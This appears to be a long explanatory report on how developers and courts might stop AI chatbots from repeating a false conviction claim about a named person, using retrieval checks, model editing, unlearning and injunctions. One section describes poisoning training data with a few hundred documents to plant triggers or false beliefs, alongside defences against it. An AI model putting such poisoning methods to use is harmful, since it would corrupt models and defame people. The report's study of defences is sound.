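The evidence that corrections help is indirect. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes research in which models rejected 93% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76% of the others. The two groups may differ in other ways, such as how much coverage they received. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, one model accepted 31% of lies after three identical reports, but only 39% of genuine updates after the same number. Putting accurate text in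 the context therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. The developer can instruct the model to give that text priority, but the model may not follow the instruction.

A third control is to decline to answer when there is no reliable source. For criminal convictions, the product could require a court record or a report from an established news organisation, with enough detail to identify the person. Without one, it would display a message that no reliable information was found. Google shows fewer summaries on some sensitive subjects. In the study of trending searches, 7.5% of political searches produced a summary, compared with 13.7% of all searches. But Google doesn't always require a source for its summaries. Agnoli and colleagues found that 327 of 3,481 health summaries cited no sources, and the share rose from 6.4% for low-risk questions to 17.6% for high-risk ones.

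### When the user supplies the claim

Users can also put the accusation into the prompt. Someone might paste the blog post and ask for a summary, or write "Venn began a two-year sentence in 2019. When was she due for release?" The answer "2021" implies that she was convicted, even though it doesn't mention a conviction.

Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, gave four open models arithmetic problems with an extra premise that the problem did not support. Some premises supplied a number the model could use, such as a price, while others were useless, such as a person's birthplace. When the premise was usable, the models were 8 to 30 percentage points less likely to respond that they couldn't answer. In one example, a model responded that there was no financial information when the premise gave Jones's birthplace, but calculated a total of $42 when the premise was that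 Jones sold each item for $3.

The models were small, and Madiraju points out that accepting a user's premise can be reasonable, since nobody had told the models to reject it. But such an instruction may not solve the problem. When Madiraju told one model to decide first whether to answer, ask for clarification or reject the question, its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%.

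Commercial chatbots did better in a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Huo (2026) reported the results in August in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*. The test used 30 questions based on foreign propaganda, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. According to Abu-Fadel, six chatbots failed to challenge the falsehood in only 12 of 180 answers, though AI summaries in search engines did worse. Reporters and fact-checkers usually don't look into an accountant's reputation the way they look into a war story. The wording of a question can also affect whether a summary appears. In the study of trending searches, Google showed a summary for 73% of questions beginning with "why" but 40% of those beginning with "did". If the same pattern holds for Venn, "Why did Venn go to prison?" is more likely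 to produce a summary than "Did Venn go to prison?"

The controls hold up differently when the claim comes from the user:

| Control | After the user pastes the accusation |
|---|---|
| Excluding the blog post | Fails, because the text reaches the model without a search |
| Inserting a correction | Still reaches the model, but competes with the user's text |
| Requiring a reliable source | Holds only if the product doesn't count the user's text as a source and checks the finished answer |

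The check has to use the retrieved pages themselves. Madiraju found that models sometimes wrote "The passage states" before a premise they had invented, which a comparison with the real passage would expose. The check must also recognise that the answer "2021" implies a conviction, so it shares the weaknesses of other entailment checks.

A request to summarise the pasted post is harder to handle, because a faithful summary repeats the accusation. The product can attribute the claim to the post and add the correction, but a rule that blocks every unsupported statement would block this summary too unless it exempted attributed claims.

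### What C-RAG guarantees

Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024), in *C-RAG*, developed an early method for certifying products that use retrieval. Like C-SafeGen, it uses a calibration sample to calculate an upper limit on average risk. If the average risk over n questions is R, one limit is the largest value of α for which

n × [R ln(R/α) + (1 − R) ln((1 − R)/(1 − α))] ≤ ln(1/δ)

where 1 − δ is the confidence level. C-RAG also calculates a limit from the binomial distribution and uses whichever is lower. With an average risk of 0.30 over 1,000 questions, the limit at 90% confidence is about 0.33.

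The meaning of this limit depends on how the developer measures risk. The C-RAG experiments used one minus a ROUGE score, which measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer. Suppose the reference is "Orla Venn was not convicted of embezzlement". The accusation "Orla Venn was convicted of embezzlement" differs by one word, so its risk is only about 0.08 on the usual version of the score. "She was only a witness at the trial" is correct, but its risk is about 0.87 because it shares only the word "was" with the reference. If the system writes several candidate answers, C-RAG counts only the one closest to the reference, which may not be the answer a user sees. A developer could instead measure whether the answer accuses Venn, but the certificate would then depend on how well that measure detects accusations.

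As with C-SafeGen, a change in the pattern of use can invalidate C-RAG's basic limit. An extended version allows changes up to a set Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical patterns to 1 for patterns with nothing in common. In the tests, the limits remained informative up to a distance of 0.2. If a newspaper article raised the share of loaded questions about Venn from 2% to 30%, the distance would be at least 0.31.

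The paper also proves that retrieval is likely to lower the limit if the search finds relevant examples often enough and the model predicts better than chance. The proof concerns a single-layer transformer that handles each retrieved example as one token. It also assumes that the answers stored with the examples are correct, so it doesn't cover a search that returns a false blog post. The limits held in experiments with Llama-2-7b, an open model from 2023, on four writing tasks.

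### A promise to check

A developer that grounds its answers can promise Venn to follow a procedure. Before the product states that a named person has a conviction, it will look for a reliable source about that person and compare the statement with it. If the source doesn't support the statement or doesn't identify the person, the product will omit the statement. An auditor could test this promise by examining the product's records of the pages, passages and check results. If the product still gave a false answer, the records would help the developer decide whether to exclude a page, repair the checker or distinguish the two women more clearly.

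The duty would have to be continuous, because pages and answers change. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. None repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive civic questions, but some presented outdated information as current, and some answers were inconsistent over time.

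Even a developer that follows this procedure every time can't guarantee that the claim will never appear. The source may be false, the search may return a page about a different Venn, and the checker may misread the answer. Grounding also doesn't change what the model learned about her in training, so the model will rely on whatever that was if the search fails and the product answers anyway.

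## Training, editing or deleting the claim from the model

A developer can also try to remove the claim about Orla Venn from the model itself by changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Whether there is anything to delete depends on why the model makes the claim.

### A learned claim and an invented one

The model may have learned the accusation from the false blog post and its copies, or it may be producing it by mistake from truthful trial reports. In the second case, no document contains the claim, and the model has no stored copy for a developer to find and delete. The developer can only make the model less likely to produce the claim.

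Even a claim that a model learned from its training data is hard to delete. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, explain that nobody can cleanly locate and delete one piece of information in a model's weights the way they could in a database. The developer can remove the documents containing the claim from the training data and retrain from scratch, but this is often too expensive for a large model. Developers have three cheaper options.

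### Training the model to refuse or correct

The simplest option is to continue training the model on examples of the desired answer. In one version, called rejection tuning, the model writes questions about a person, and the developer trains it to answer each one with "I do not know the answer." For Venn, the developer could instead train it to answer with an approved statement about her testimony.

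A more thorough version teaches the model the truth through documents. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had a language model write articles, textbook passages and other texts that treated an invented fact as true. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, on 40,000 of these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The model then used the fact in related tasks and defended it in debates, unless the fact contradicted basic knowledge of the world. Putting the fact in the model's instructions also changed its answers, but the effect often disappeared when the model was challenged. A developer could use the same training method to teach a model that Venn was a witness.

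Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found in *Negation Neglect* that training models on documents that flag a claim as false makes them treat the claim as true. "Venn gave evidence for the prosecution" is therefore safer training text than "Venn was never convicted of embezzlement", provided it is accurate. An article that refutes the blog post could teach the model the accusation.

### Editing the link between a name and a fact

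Model editing tries to change one fact and leave the rest alone. Many methods first locate the weights that matter most when the model recalls the fact. In ROME, a well-known example, these form a matrix W in one layer of the network. W turns a list of numbers k, which represents the subject's name, into another list v, which carries information about the subject to later layers. The software works out a new list v′ that would make the model complete "Orla Venn's role in the trial was" with "witness". It then replaces W with a matrix W′ for which

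W′k = v′

while disturbing the results for other names as little as possible. The florist has the same name, so if the model represents both women by similar numbers, an edit meant for one will affect the other.

Published success rates for editing were around 96%, but *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that the usual tests were far too easy. They fed the model the correct answer token by token as it replied, and ignored anything it wrote beyond the length of that answer. Under realistic conditions, six editing methods corrected an average of 38.5% of the answers that Llama-2-7b-chat had got wrong. On Llama-3-8b, switching to realistic conditions lowered ROME's score from 99% to 69% for the original questions and from 87% to 57% for rephrased ones.

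Two of the methods did especially badly because the edited models gave the right answer and then added false information. An answer that began "Venn was a witness" and went on to invent a conviction would still defame her. Success also fell with more edits, to about 10% on average after 1,000 of them.

### Unlearning

Unlearning starts with two collections of text. The forget set, F, contains what the model should stop producing, and the retain set, R, contains what it should keep. The loss on a text is the average of −ln p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each token, so less likely text has a higher loss. A standard method, gradient difference, looks for weights θ that minimise

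−L_F(θ) + λ × L_R(θ)

L_F and L_R are the average losses on the forget set and the retain set. Because of the minus sign, training lowers the probability the model assigns to the forget set, and λ sets the weight of the retain set. For example, if the probability of "convicted" after Venn's name falls from 10% to 0.1%, the loss on that token rises from 2.3 to 6.9.

The loss on the forget set has no upper limit, so the software can keep lowering the total by making that set ever less likely, which damages the model elsewhere. A later method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), makes smaller updates for a text once it is much less likely than it was originally.

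For Venn, F would contain many versions of the accusation, and R would contain accounts of her testimony and of the florist's conviction. If the accusation is the model's guess, the developer can ask the model about Venn repeatedly and put the false answers in F. This suppresses the guess without removing its source. But the formula acts on particular texts of the accusation rather than on its meaning, so its effect on wordings outside F depends on how well the training generalises.

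### Tests on real people

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) ran the main test of unlearning for real people, *RWKU*, in which they tried to make models forget famous people such as Stephen King. They scored each reply by how much of the correct answer's wording it contained. The table gives average scores for Llama-3-8B over 100 people. Lower is better in the first three columns, and higher is better in the last.

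| Method | Filling in blanks | Ordinary questions | Adversarial questions | Questions about related facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 85.3 |
| Refusal training | 72.7 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 45.6 |
| Raising the loss on F only | 39.1 | 31.6 | 46.7 | 73.6 |
| NPO | 33.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 69.9 |
| An instruction to act as if it had forgotten | 26.2 | 1.9 | 10.3 | 46.5 |

Refusal training worked well on questions, but the model could still complete most sentences about the person. The instruction, which doesn't change the weights, produced the lowest scores on everything the model was supposed to forget. It was much less effective on a smaller model, Phi-3 Mini, where the score for ordinary questions fell only from 47.4 to 34.6.

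Every method also worsened the model's answers about related facts. A model trained to forget King should no longer be able to answer who wrote *The Shining*, but should still be able to answer who plays Jack Torrance in the film. Refusal training cut the score on questions of the second kind by almost half. One way this happens, according to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), is that unlearning can turn words from the forget set into triggers that worsen the answers to any question containing them. Venn's name appears in every accusation in F, so a harmless question about her career could get a worse answer.

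A low score doesn't show what the model does instead. Jin and colleagues found that refusal training usually led to refusals, while NPO and simply raising the loss tended to produce a different wrong answer. If the model stops saying that Venn was convicted of embezzlement but starts saying that she was convicted of fraud, the developer has kept its promise without helping her. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) found similar drops on this benchmark for models that still answered a broad range of questions and models that refused almost everything.

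The benchmark also differs from Venn's case because it tests erasing everything about people who appear in a great deal of training text, and the erased information is true. A claim from a few web pages may be easier to suppress, but the facts worth keeping about Venn are much more closely related to the claim being removed.

### How removed knowledge returns

In *TULIP* (2026), a test on invented authors, the unlearning method NPO (negative preference optimization) and a variant of it looked much less effective when the questions were reworded. The paper's own method held up under rewording, but heavily compressing the model weakened it.

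A model can also still answer indirect questions that depend on a claim it no longer states. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that no longer states Tom Cruise's nationality but can still name the continent his country is in. Similarly, a model that has stopped calling Venn a convict might still answer a question about when she left prison.

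One study tested six unlearning methods on three open models, using encyclopedia facts and the Harry Potter books, and measured how many apparently forgotten answers came back. Sampling at a temperature above zero brought back between 4% and 96% of the answers to direct questions, depending on the method and model. A developer that tests only at temperature zero could therefore miss most of what remains. No method combined thorough forgetting, resistance to recovery and an undamaged model. The method that best resisted recovery on Llama-3.1-8B halved the model's score on a reasoning test.

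Developers often make a model cheaper to run by rounding its weights to a small number of levels, which is called quantization. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reported that this can inadvertently undo unlearning, and *QUAIL* (2026) explains why. Suppose the levels are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.34. Both values round to 0.3, so the change disappears. With 16 levels (4-bit quantization), more than 99.9% of weights rounded to the same level before and after standard unlearning. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026), models that had unlearned a set of news articles kept about 13% of the original knowledge at full precision but 54% after 4-bit quantization.

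Further training has a similar effect. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites recovery rates above 88% when someone retrains a model on part of the forgotten material, and notes that training on unrelated tasks can also reverse unlearning. The survey cites a case in which training on ten unrelated examples restored most of the dangerous knowledge a model had supposedly lost. It reports the conclusion that existing unlearning methods mostly hide knowledge, much as refusal training does.

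### Removing data and suppressing an output

Bogen and colleagues argue that people use "unlearning" for two goals: removal, which ends the influence of particular training data on the weights, and suppression, which makes the model or product less likely to produce certain outputs. Suppressing a document completely may leave its influence in the weights, and a model may produce the document's claims even if it was never trained on the document.

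In one of their examples, a developer deletes every document containing a phone number and retrains the model from scratch, but the model may still generate that number because it has learned what phone numbers look like. In another, a user supplies details about a person, and the model infers that person's health from what it learned about similar people. A model trained without any text about Venn could make the same kind of inference if a user mentioned that she was an accountant in an embezzlement trial.

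Removal might still help her. In the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model declined by default to answer questions about unfamiliar people. A model that had never encountered Venn's name might therefore not guess, but articles about the florist would keep the name familiar. Deleting every report of the trial would also delete the evidence that the accountant was only a witness.

Data-protection rights to erasure may require removal, but Venn asked for suppression. Bogen and colleagues consider suppression necessarily imperfect and doubt that unlearning will ever achieve full legal compliance.

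Unlearning researchers' strongest reply is that the changes can be made to last. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) agree that existing methods are shallow, but say this is because most of them alter internal signals that the forget set (the text to be unlearned) shares with ordinary text. Altering these signals damages the model's other abilities, and further training quickly restores the signals. RepSelect finds the strongest shared directions in the proposed weight changes, weakens them, and applies the rest, which is more specific to the forget set.

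Sondej and colleagues tested RepSelect on three models and five collections of text, including the benchmark of famous people. They then retrained each model on related material to try to bring the unwanted answers back. In all 15 combinations of model and text, the reduction in the answers' probability that remained after retraining was at least four times as large with RepSelect as with the best of five older methods. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed within one or two percentage points of the original.

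This is good evidence that unlearning need not be superficial, but a lasting reduction can still be small. On one collection, the probability of each token fell by 13%. They point out that this compounds, leaving a 50-token answer with about 0.1% of its original probability. At the same rate, a 12-token accusation would keep about 19%, and a one-word "Yes" would keep 87%. The method also does little to answer the objection about invented claims, because a guess about Venn draws on general knowledge of accountants and trials, which RepSelect is designed to preserve.

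### False claims planted in training data

Someone who wants a model to accuse Venn could publish the claim widely and wait for developers to collect it as training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, even though the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents planted hidden triggers for unwanted behaviour, not false claims about people, so the number of pages needed to defame Venn is unknown.

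The experiments by Slocum and colleagues suggest that such a claim could be hard to remove once a model has learned it. When they told a model that its training had included something false and that it should rely on common sense, it rejected the planted facts only slightly more often. The planting worked best with plausible falsehoods, and an accusation against an obscure accountant would be plausible because it contradicts nothing else the model has learned. But the experiments used thousands of documents in a concentrated final round of training, which is far more exposure than a few blog posts would get.

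*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) offers a mathematical guarantee against planted data. The developer divides the training examples into separate groups, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every token. Each example belongs to one group, so changing it can affect at most one vote. Suppose 500 models all vote for "witness" after "Orla Venn was a". If an attacker corrupts 249 of them, "witness" still wins by 251 votes to 249. The guarantee specifies the minimum number of examples an attacker would have to change to make a chosen token or phrase win.

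Researchers trained 500 copies of a model with one billion weights on a total of 50,000 examples of calls to software tools. For the median test case, the certificate covered 249 altered examples, or 0.5% of the data. Running all the copies one after another on a single processor took 150 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel would restore the speed but need far more hardware.

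The guarantee leaves most of Venn's problem untouched:

- All 500 copies started from the same pretrained model, so a blog post in the pretraining data could influence every vote.
- The certificate concerns exact strings of tokens, so a paraphrase of the accusation needs a certificate of its own.
- Ghitu and Wicker exclude attacks through prompts, other evasion while the model is in use, and hidden triggers.
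- If most of the copies guess that Venn was convicted, the accusation wins the vote without any planted data.

### Downloaded copies and new versions

A developer that publishes a model's weights can later remove a claim and release a corrected file, but it can't change or recall the copies people have already downloaded. Someone who downloads the corrected file may also accidentally undo the correction by compressing the model to fit on a laptop or training it for another purpose. Sondej and colleagues therefore regard lasting removal before release as especially important for open models.

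A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can replace the old model for all users at once. But the correction changes one model's weights, and those don't correspond directly to the weights of a newly trained model. Bogen and colleagues point out that training involves chance, for example in the order of the documents, so even two models trained on the same data may answer the same prompt very differently. The developer can reuse its forget set, retain set and test questions for Venn, but it has to repeat the correction and the tests for each new version. It should run those tests after the last round of training, on the compressed model that users get, at that model's normal temperature.

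Correcting the model for other people can also disturb Venn's correction. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) describes making a small Llama model forget 20 famous people in five successive groups. The model's usefulness fluctuated or declined under standard methods but stayed stable under the paper's proposed technique. A developer that corrects its model for many people in turn would therefore need to rerun Venn's tests after each change, including those unrelated to her.

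## What courts have ordered AI companies to stop saying

Even if the developer promises nothing, Orla Venn could ask a court for an injunction, which is an order to do or stop doing something, backed by penalties. German courts have issued at least three against AI companies over false statements. None of these three cases involved a proven method for keeping the statement out of every future answer.

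### Orders from Hamburg, Munich and Aachen

On 6 August 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave a user of the social network X a list of German organisations that supposedly relied on state funding. Grok said that one of them, the political campaigning association Campact, got a high share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly. On 23 September, Hamburg's regional court prohibited xAI from making or spreading the claim (LG Hamburg, 2025).

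The order quotes Grok's whole post and underlines the part it bans. It ties the ban to that post, identified by account, user and date. Each further violation can cost xAI up to €250,000 or lead to detention for up to six months. Someone who makes a damaging factual claim in Germany generally has to show that it is true. xAI offered nothing to support this one, so the judges treated it as false. They saw no reason to think that users discount what an AI writes. Grok's description of its own answers as based on facts gives them extra weight.

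Campact learned of the claim because the exchange was public, according to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*. But Venn may never see the private conversations in which a chatbot accuses her.

The Munich case concerned Google's AI summaries about two publishers. The text changed from one search to the next, and the publishers recorded two different versions, on 20 and 26 January 2026. On 2 February their lawyers demanded that Google stop. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and directed the lawyers to an online form. About three weeks later, it asked for more information. By the publishers' account, a search on 10 February still produced a summary similar in its main points. Later summaries included an express warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company that came up in similar contexts.

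In its judgment of 28 May, LG München I went beyond the exact words of the summaries and prohibited Google from asserting or spreading eight claims about one publisher and seven about the other. Google may not claim, for example, that the publishers lure customers into "subscription traps", that they keep demanding payment from people who have paid, or that they often change names to avoid being traced. The words "as shown below" and images of the summaries follow each list of claims. The maximum penalties are the same as in Hamburg, and members of Google's management would serve any detention.

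Google objected that the publishers did not say which searches the ban would cover. The judges thought the publishers did not need to, because the images identified the statements precisely enough. Such an order therefore seems to apply however a user phrases the search, which is what Venn would need.

The judges also banned the statement that the publishers were known for dubious practices, although they classed it as mainly an opinion, which German law protects more strongly than a factual claim. They banned it because it rested on a false connection to other firms. On this reasoning, Venn might obtain an order against "Venn is not someone to trust with money" if the chatbot gave an invented conviction as the reason.

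The judges rejected part of the publishers' request. The publishers failed to show that one claim, about working with a debt-collection company, was false, and the judges did not consider it damaging enough to make Google prove it true. Another claim appeared in neither summary, and the judges would not ban a conclusion that readers might draw for themselves.

The third order is the closest to Venn's case. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, describes a doctor who had been a senior physician and professor at a university hospital until June 2026. On 28 August, a colleague told him about the answer that Google's AI Mode, which responds in full paragraphs, gave to a search for his name and the German word for suspension from work. It said he had been suspended, had a criminal conviction and had been through several employment lawsuits. All of this concerned another former professor.

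The doctor wrote to Google the same day, and Google declined to act. A lawyer's warning on 15 September had no effect either, and searches with additional terms brought up similar texts. On 24 September, less than four weeks after the colleague's call, the regional court in Aachen banned three versions of the text. That is quick for a court, but the false claim of a conviction still stayed online for weeks.

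### Why a missing text did not save Google

Google argued in Munich that no order was necessary. It said machine learning had revised the summary, so users could no longer call up the disputed text and there was no longer a risk of repetition.

The judges accepted that the summaries varied and that the original versions were not appearing at the time. But Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if the statements appeared again, which is the usual way to remove the risk of repetition under German law. Even on Google's own account, no one could be sure that its algorithms would not produce the statements again. *KI Flash* (2026), a commentary by the law firm SKW Schwarz, concludes that switching off a particular answer is not enough.

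A developer's inability to promise that its model will never repeat a claim therefore also gives a German court a reason to issue the order. A developer could at least argue that an injunction was pointless if it had proved its product could not repeat the claim, but if it had only measured a low failure rate, it would be in much the same position as Google. It could sign the undertaking instead, but would then owe Venn money if the claim returned through the developer's own fault.

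LG München I also thought Google could have prevented the problem by comparing its summary with the pages behind it, which would have exposed the invented connection without Google having to contact anybody. The court distinguished this from ordinary search results, where the operator has no contact with the people who wrote the pages and can't easily verify what they wrote. It left open whether the duty to check starts only with a complaint, because Google had received one and still had not checked. It added that the publishers could not have sued the websites instead, because no website had made the statement.

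Such a comparison would not catch a summary that faithfully repeats the false blog post about Venn. According to Pfitzer, the Aachen judges suggested another check, reasoning that Google would have discovered the mistake if it had put the doctor's objections to its own AI. This may be true of his case, but it is a poor general test because language models tend to accept what users tell them. A florist with a real conviction might persuade the same AI that she had none. The judges had better evidence in the doctor's sworn statement and their own knowledge that the criminal case had concerned somebody else.

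### The Berlin decision

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took a different view of Google's role. A perfume company wanted to stop Google's AI from naming its brands when users asked for "scent twins", cheaper imitations of well-known perfumes. LG Berlin II (2026) rejected the application. The court explained that, under European trade mark law, an injunction can only target someone who can end the use of the mark. It held that Google did not steer the content of the answers, which depended on what third parties had published and how well it matched the question. The court also considered that users recognise the text as a new format for search results.

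The Munich judges said that only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms, which is partly right. Google decides whether to offer the feature, which instructions to give the model and what checks to run on the output, although it doesn't choose the sentences. Control over those decisions seems to be what matters for an order to stop a statement, because it is enough to block an answer that nobody at Google wrote.

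SKW Schwarz argues that the two decisions don't necessarily conflict. The Berlin case was about trade marks, and the summaries there largely reflected the linked pages, whereas the Munich summaries added connections that no page contained. This distinction would favour Venn if the chatbot had invented her conviction. But it is not entirely clear-cut, because the Munich court also held Google responsible for claims that might have come from anonymous customer reviews.

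Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported in June that Google would appeal the Munich judgment, so a higher court may have to decide the case. The publishers can enforce the ban in the meantime because it is an interim injunction. Companies may also be able to use competition law against false AI text. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* reports that a Frankfurt court believes such text may obstruct competition under certain conditions.

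### How much rewording an order covers

The Aachen order bans three versions of a text, but a model can easily write others. German courts deal with this through the same-core rule (*Kerntheorie*), which extends an injunction to every statement that keeps the characteristic content of the banned one, even in different words.

Because a breach can lead to punishment, the court that enforces the order may extend it only to variations whose substance the original court has already examined and found unlawful, so a new accusation needs a new order.

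Suppose a German court bans the claim that Orla Venn was convicted of embezzlement. "A jury found Venn guilty of embezzling her employer's money" has the same core. "Venn was accused of embezzlement" probably does not, since an accusation is a different fact from a conviction. "Venn was convicted of fraud" is difficult because her clients would hardly notice the change, but the court that issued the ban would have considered only whether she was convicted of embezzlement.

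In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland* (2019), the European Union's highest court considered equivalent statements, which are worded differently from a banned statement but covered by the same order. A Facebook user had shared an article about Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian Green politician, and called her a "lousy traitor of the people" and a "corrupt oaf". The Austrian courts found the comment unlawful and then had to decide whether Facebook must also remove the same insults when other users posted them.

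EU law forbids courts from making a host, a company that stores other people's content, monitor everything on its service. But the Court of Justice held that a national court may order a host to remove posts identical to one already found illegal, and equivalent posts whose message is essentially unchanged. The order has to specify what to look for, such as the person's name and the circumstances of the original violation. Any differences in wording must be small enough that the host can find the posts with automated search tools and doesn't have to assess each one independently.

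In its Facebook ruling, the Court assumed that software can recognise rewordings without assessing them. A list of phrases can do this but misses most paraphrases, while a trained classifier has to assess what the text means. The Court said Facebook's staff did not have to make an independent assessment, but it did not explain how a program could recognise an equivalent statement without making one.

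The two tests would probably apply to answers about Venn as follows:

| Output | Same-core rule | *Glawischnig-Piesczek* |
|---|---|---|
| "A jury found the accountant Orla Venn guilty of embezzlement." | Covered | Covered, if the order describes the claim well enough |
| "Yes", after a question about her conviction | Probably covered | Doubtful, because a search of the answer finds neither her name nor the claim |
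| "According to a blog post, Venn was convicted of embezzlement." | Covered if the order also bans spreading the claim | Probably covered |
| "A blog post reported that Venn was convicted, but she was only a witness." | Not covered | Not covered, though a crude search tool might remove it |
| "Venn was accused of embezzlement." | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |

A developer may not be able to rely on the more lenient European test. *Glawischnig-Piesczek* protects companies that store what other people write, and LG München I refused to treat Google as a host because the summaries were Google's own content. If other courts agree, a developer can't object that recognising a paraphrase takes judgment, because its own product generated the paraphrase.

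The orders may also apply in other countries. The Court of Justice held that EU law did not prevent a national court from ordering worldwide removal, within the limits of international law. The Munich judges declined to limit their ban to Germany, citing the rules under which EU countries recognise each other's judgments. Relying on a filter that works only in German would therefore be risky.

### American courts and bans on libel

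If the developer is American, Venn's lawyer might prefer to sue in the United States, but courts there are much less willing to ban a statement. For most of the country's history, they followed the maxim that equity will not enjoin a libel, so a defamed person could win damages but not an order against repeating the accusation. This was partly because judges decided on injunctions without a jury, while juries traditionally decided whether words were libellous.

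The other reason is the First Amendment. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, a government order that forbids speech before it takes place. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down an order that had shut down a newspaper as "malicious, scandalous and defamatory". Damages punish a statement after a court has heard the evidence, whereas an injunction can also deter people from making lawful statements.

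Many American courts now accept a narrow exception. In *Balboa Island Village Inn v. Lemen* (2007), a woman had accused a neighbouring restaurant of selling tainted food and of involvement in prostitution. The California Supreme Court held that once a trial had established that specific statements were defamatory, a judge could order her not to repeat them. But it found the original injunction too broad, partly because that injunction would have stopped her from complaining to the authorities.

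The Texas Supreme Court rejected even this compromise in *Kinney v. Barnes* (2014). It would allow an order to delete a statement that a court had found defamatory, but not a ban on repeating it. The same words can be harmless or true in a different context, so a ban may catch protected speech. If the ban is narrow enough to avoid that, the speaker can evade it by rewording the statement. The legal scholar Erwin Chemerinsky had already argued that any effective injunction would be too broad.

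Developers face the same choice when they ban words or phrases. American judges reached this conclusion about human speakers, who can at least understand what an order is for. A phrase filter applies even a badly chosen phrase as written, whatever the judge meant.

Courts have not settled how far these free-speech objections apply to chatbots. LG München I gave Google's freedom of expression relatively little weight because the summaries came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction. An American court could reason differently, since the First Amendment also protects people's interest in receiving information. In 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. That case concerned a teenager's suicide, not defamation.

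#### Lawsuits for money

The best-known American cases about false AI statements have not resolved the question, because the plaintiffs wanted damages. Mark Walters asked for money from OpenAI, so the Georgia court did not have to decide whether it could order the company to stop ChatGPT from accusing him. His defeat in May 2025 is therefore weak evidence about whether Venn could obtain an injunction. The judge found that the journalist had not been misled and saw no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent. An American defamation plaintiff normally has to prove some kind of fault to win damages, whereas a German court can issue an injunction without it.

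Walters also had not asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction, which counted against his claim for punitive damages under Georgia law. Venn's letter would avoid this mistake and make it harder for the developer to argue later that it did not know about the problem.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware's Superior Court in October 2025 for at least $15 million. He alleges that its AI models falsely accused him of serious crimes, including sexual assault. On 24 July 2026 the court denied Google's motion to dismiss. The ruling allows the case to continue, but it does not establish that Google defamed Starbuck or require the company to stop making any claim about him. The Superior Court mainly awards damages, while Delaware's separate Court of Chancery handles most requests for injunctions.

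A large damages award to Starbuck would still give Google a strong reason to keep the accusations from appearing again, and Google could decide how to do so. But to win damages herself, Venn would have to prove harm she may not know about, such as a client who never called.

### Data-protection complaints

In Europe, Venn could also complain to a data-protection authority. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and gives people the right to have false data corrected or erased. The Munich publishers could not use these rights, because the GDPR protects only natural persons.

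In April 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date, and could not block it without also blocking other information about the person. A wrong date of birth does little damage, but it makes a good legal test because the correct date is indisputable.

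The group's second complaint, filed with Norway's regulator in March 2025, is much closer to Venn's problem. ChatGPT had told Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen, that he had murdered two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The story was invented, but it included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. noyb asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output, adjust the model to stop producing inaccurate results about him, and pay a fine.

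By then ChatGPT could search the web and had stopped repeating the story. noyb objected that the false information might still be in the model. The judges in Munich had a similar objection to Google's argument, but they were worried about what the system might say next. A regulator that shares noyb's concern would have to decide whether OpenAI must change the model's weights or only keep the accusation from reaching users. There may be no stored record to erase, as with an invented claim about Venn.

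European complaints can move slowly because the authority that receives one may have to refer it to the authority in the country where the company has its main European office, which for OpenAI is Ireland. Meanwhile, Venn could ask OpenAI to add her name to its blocklist. That is far less than noyb asked for, and it might not be possible because the florist has the same name.

### When a court punishes a breach

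German courts can issue an injunction against anyone who causes an unlawful interference, regardless of fault, as LG München I noted. But a court can fine a company for breaching the injunction only if the breach was intentional or negligent. The Federal Constitutional Court established this requirement in 1966, reasoning that the fine is partly a punishment and that punishment requires guilt. To decide whether a company is at fault, judges consider the conduct of the people who run it, including how they organised compliance.

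The company must do everything possible and reasonable to prevent another violation. This may include taking active steps, even though the order only prohibits something. Neither the Hamburg nor the Munich court specified what those steps were or what error rate would be acceptable.

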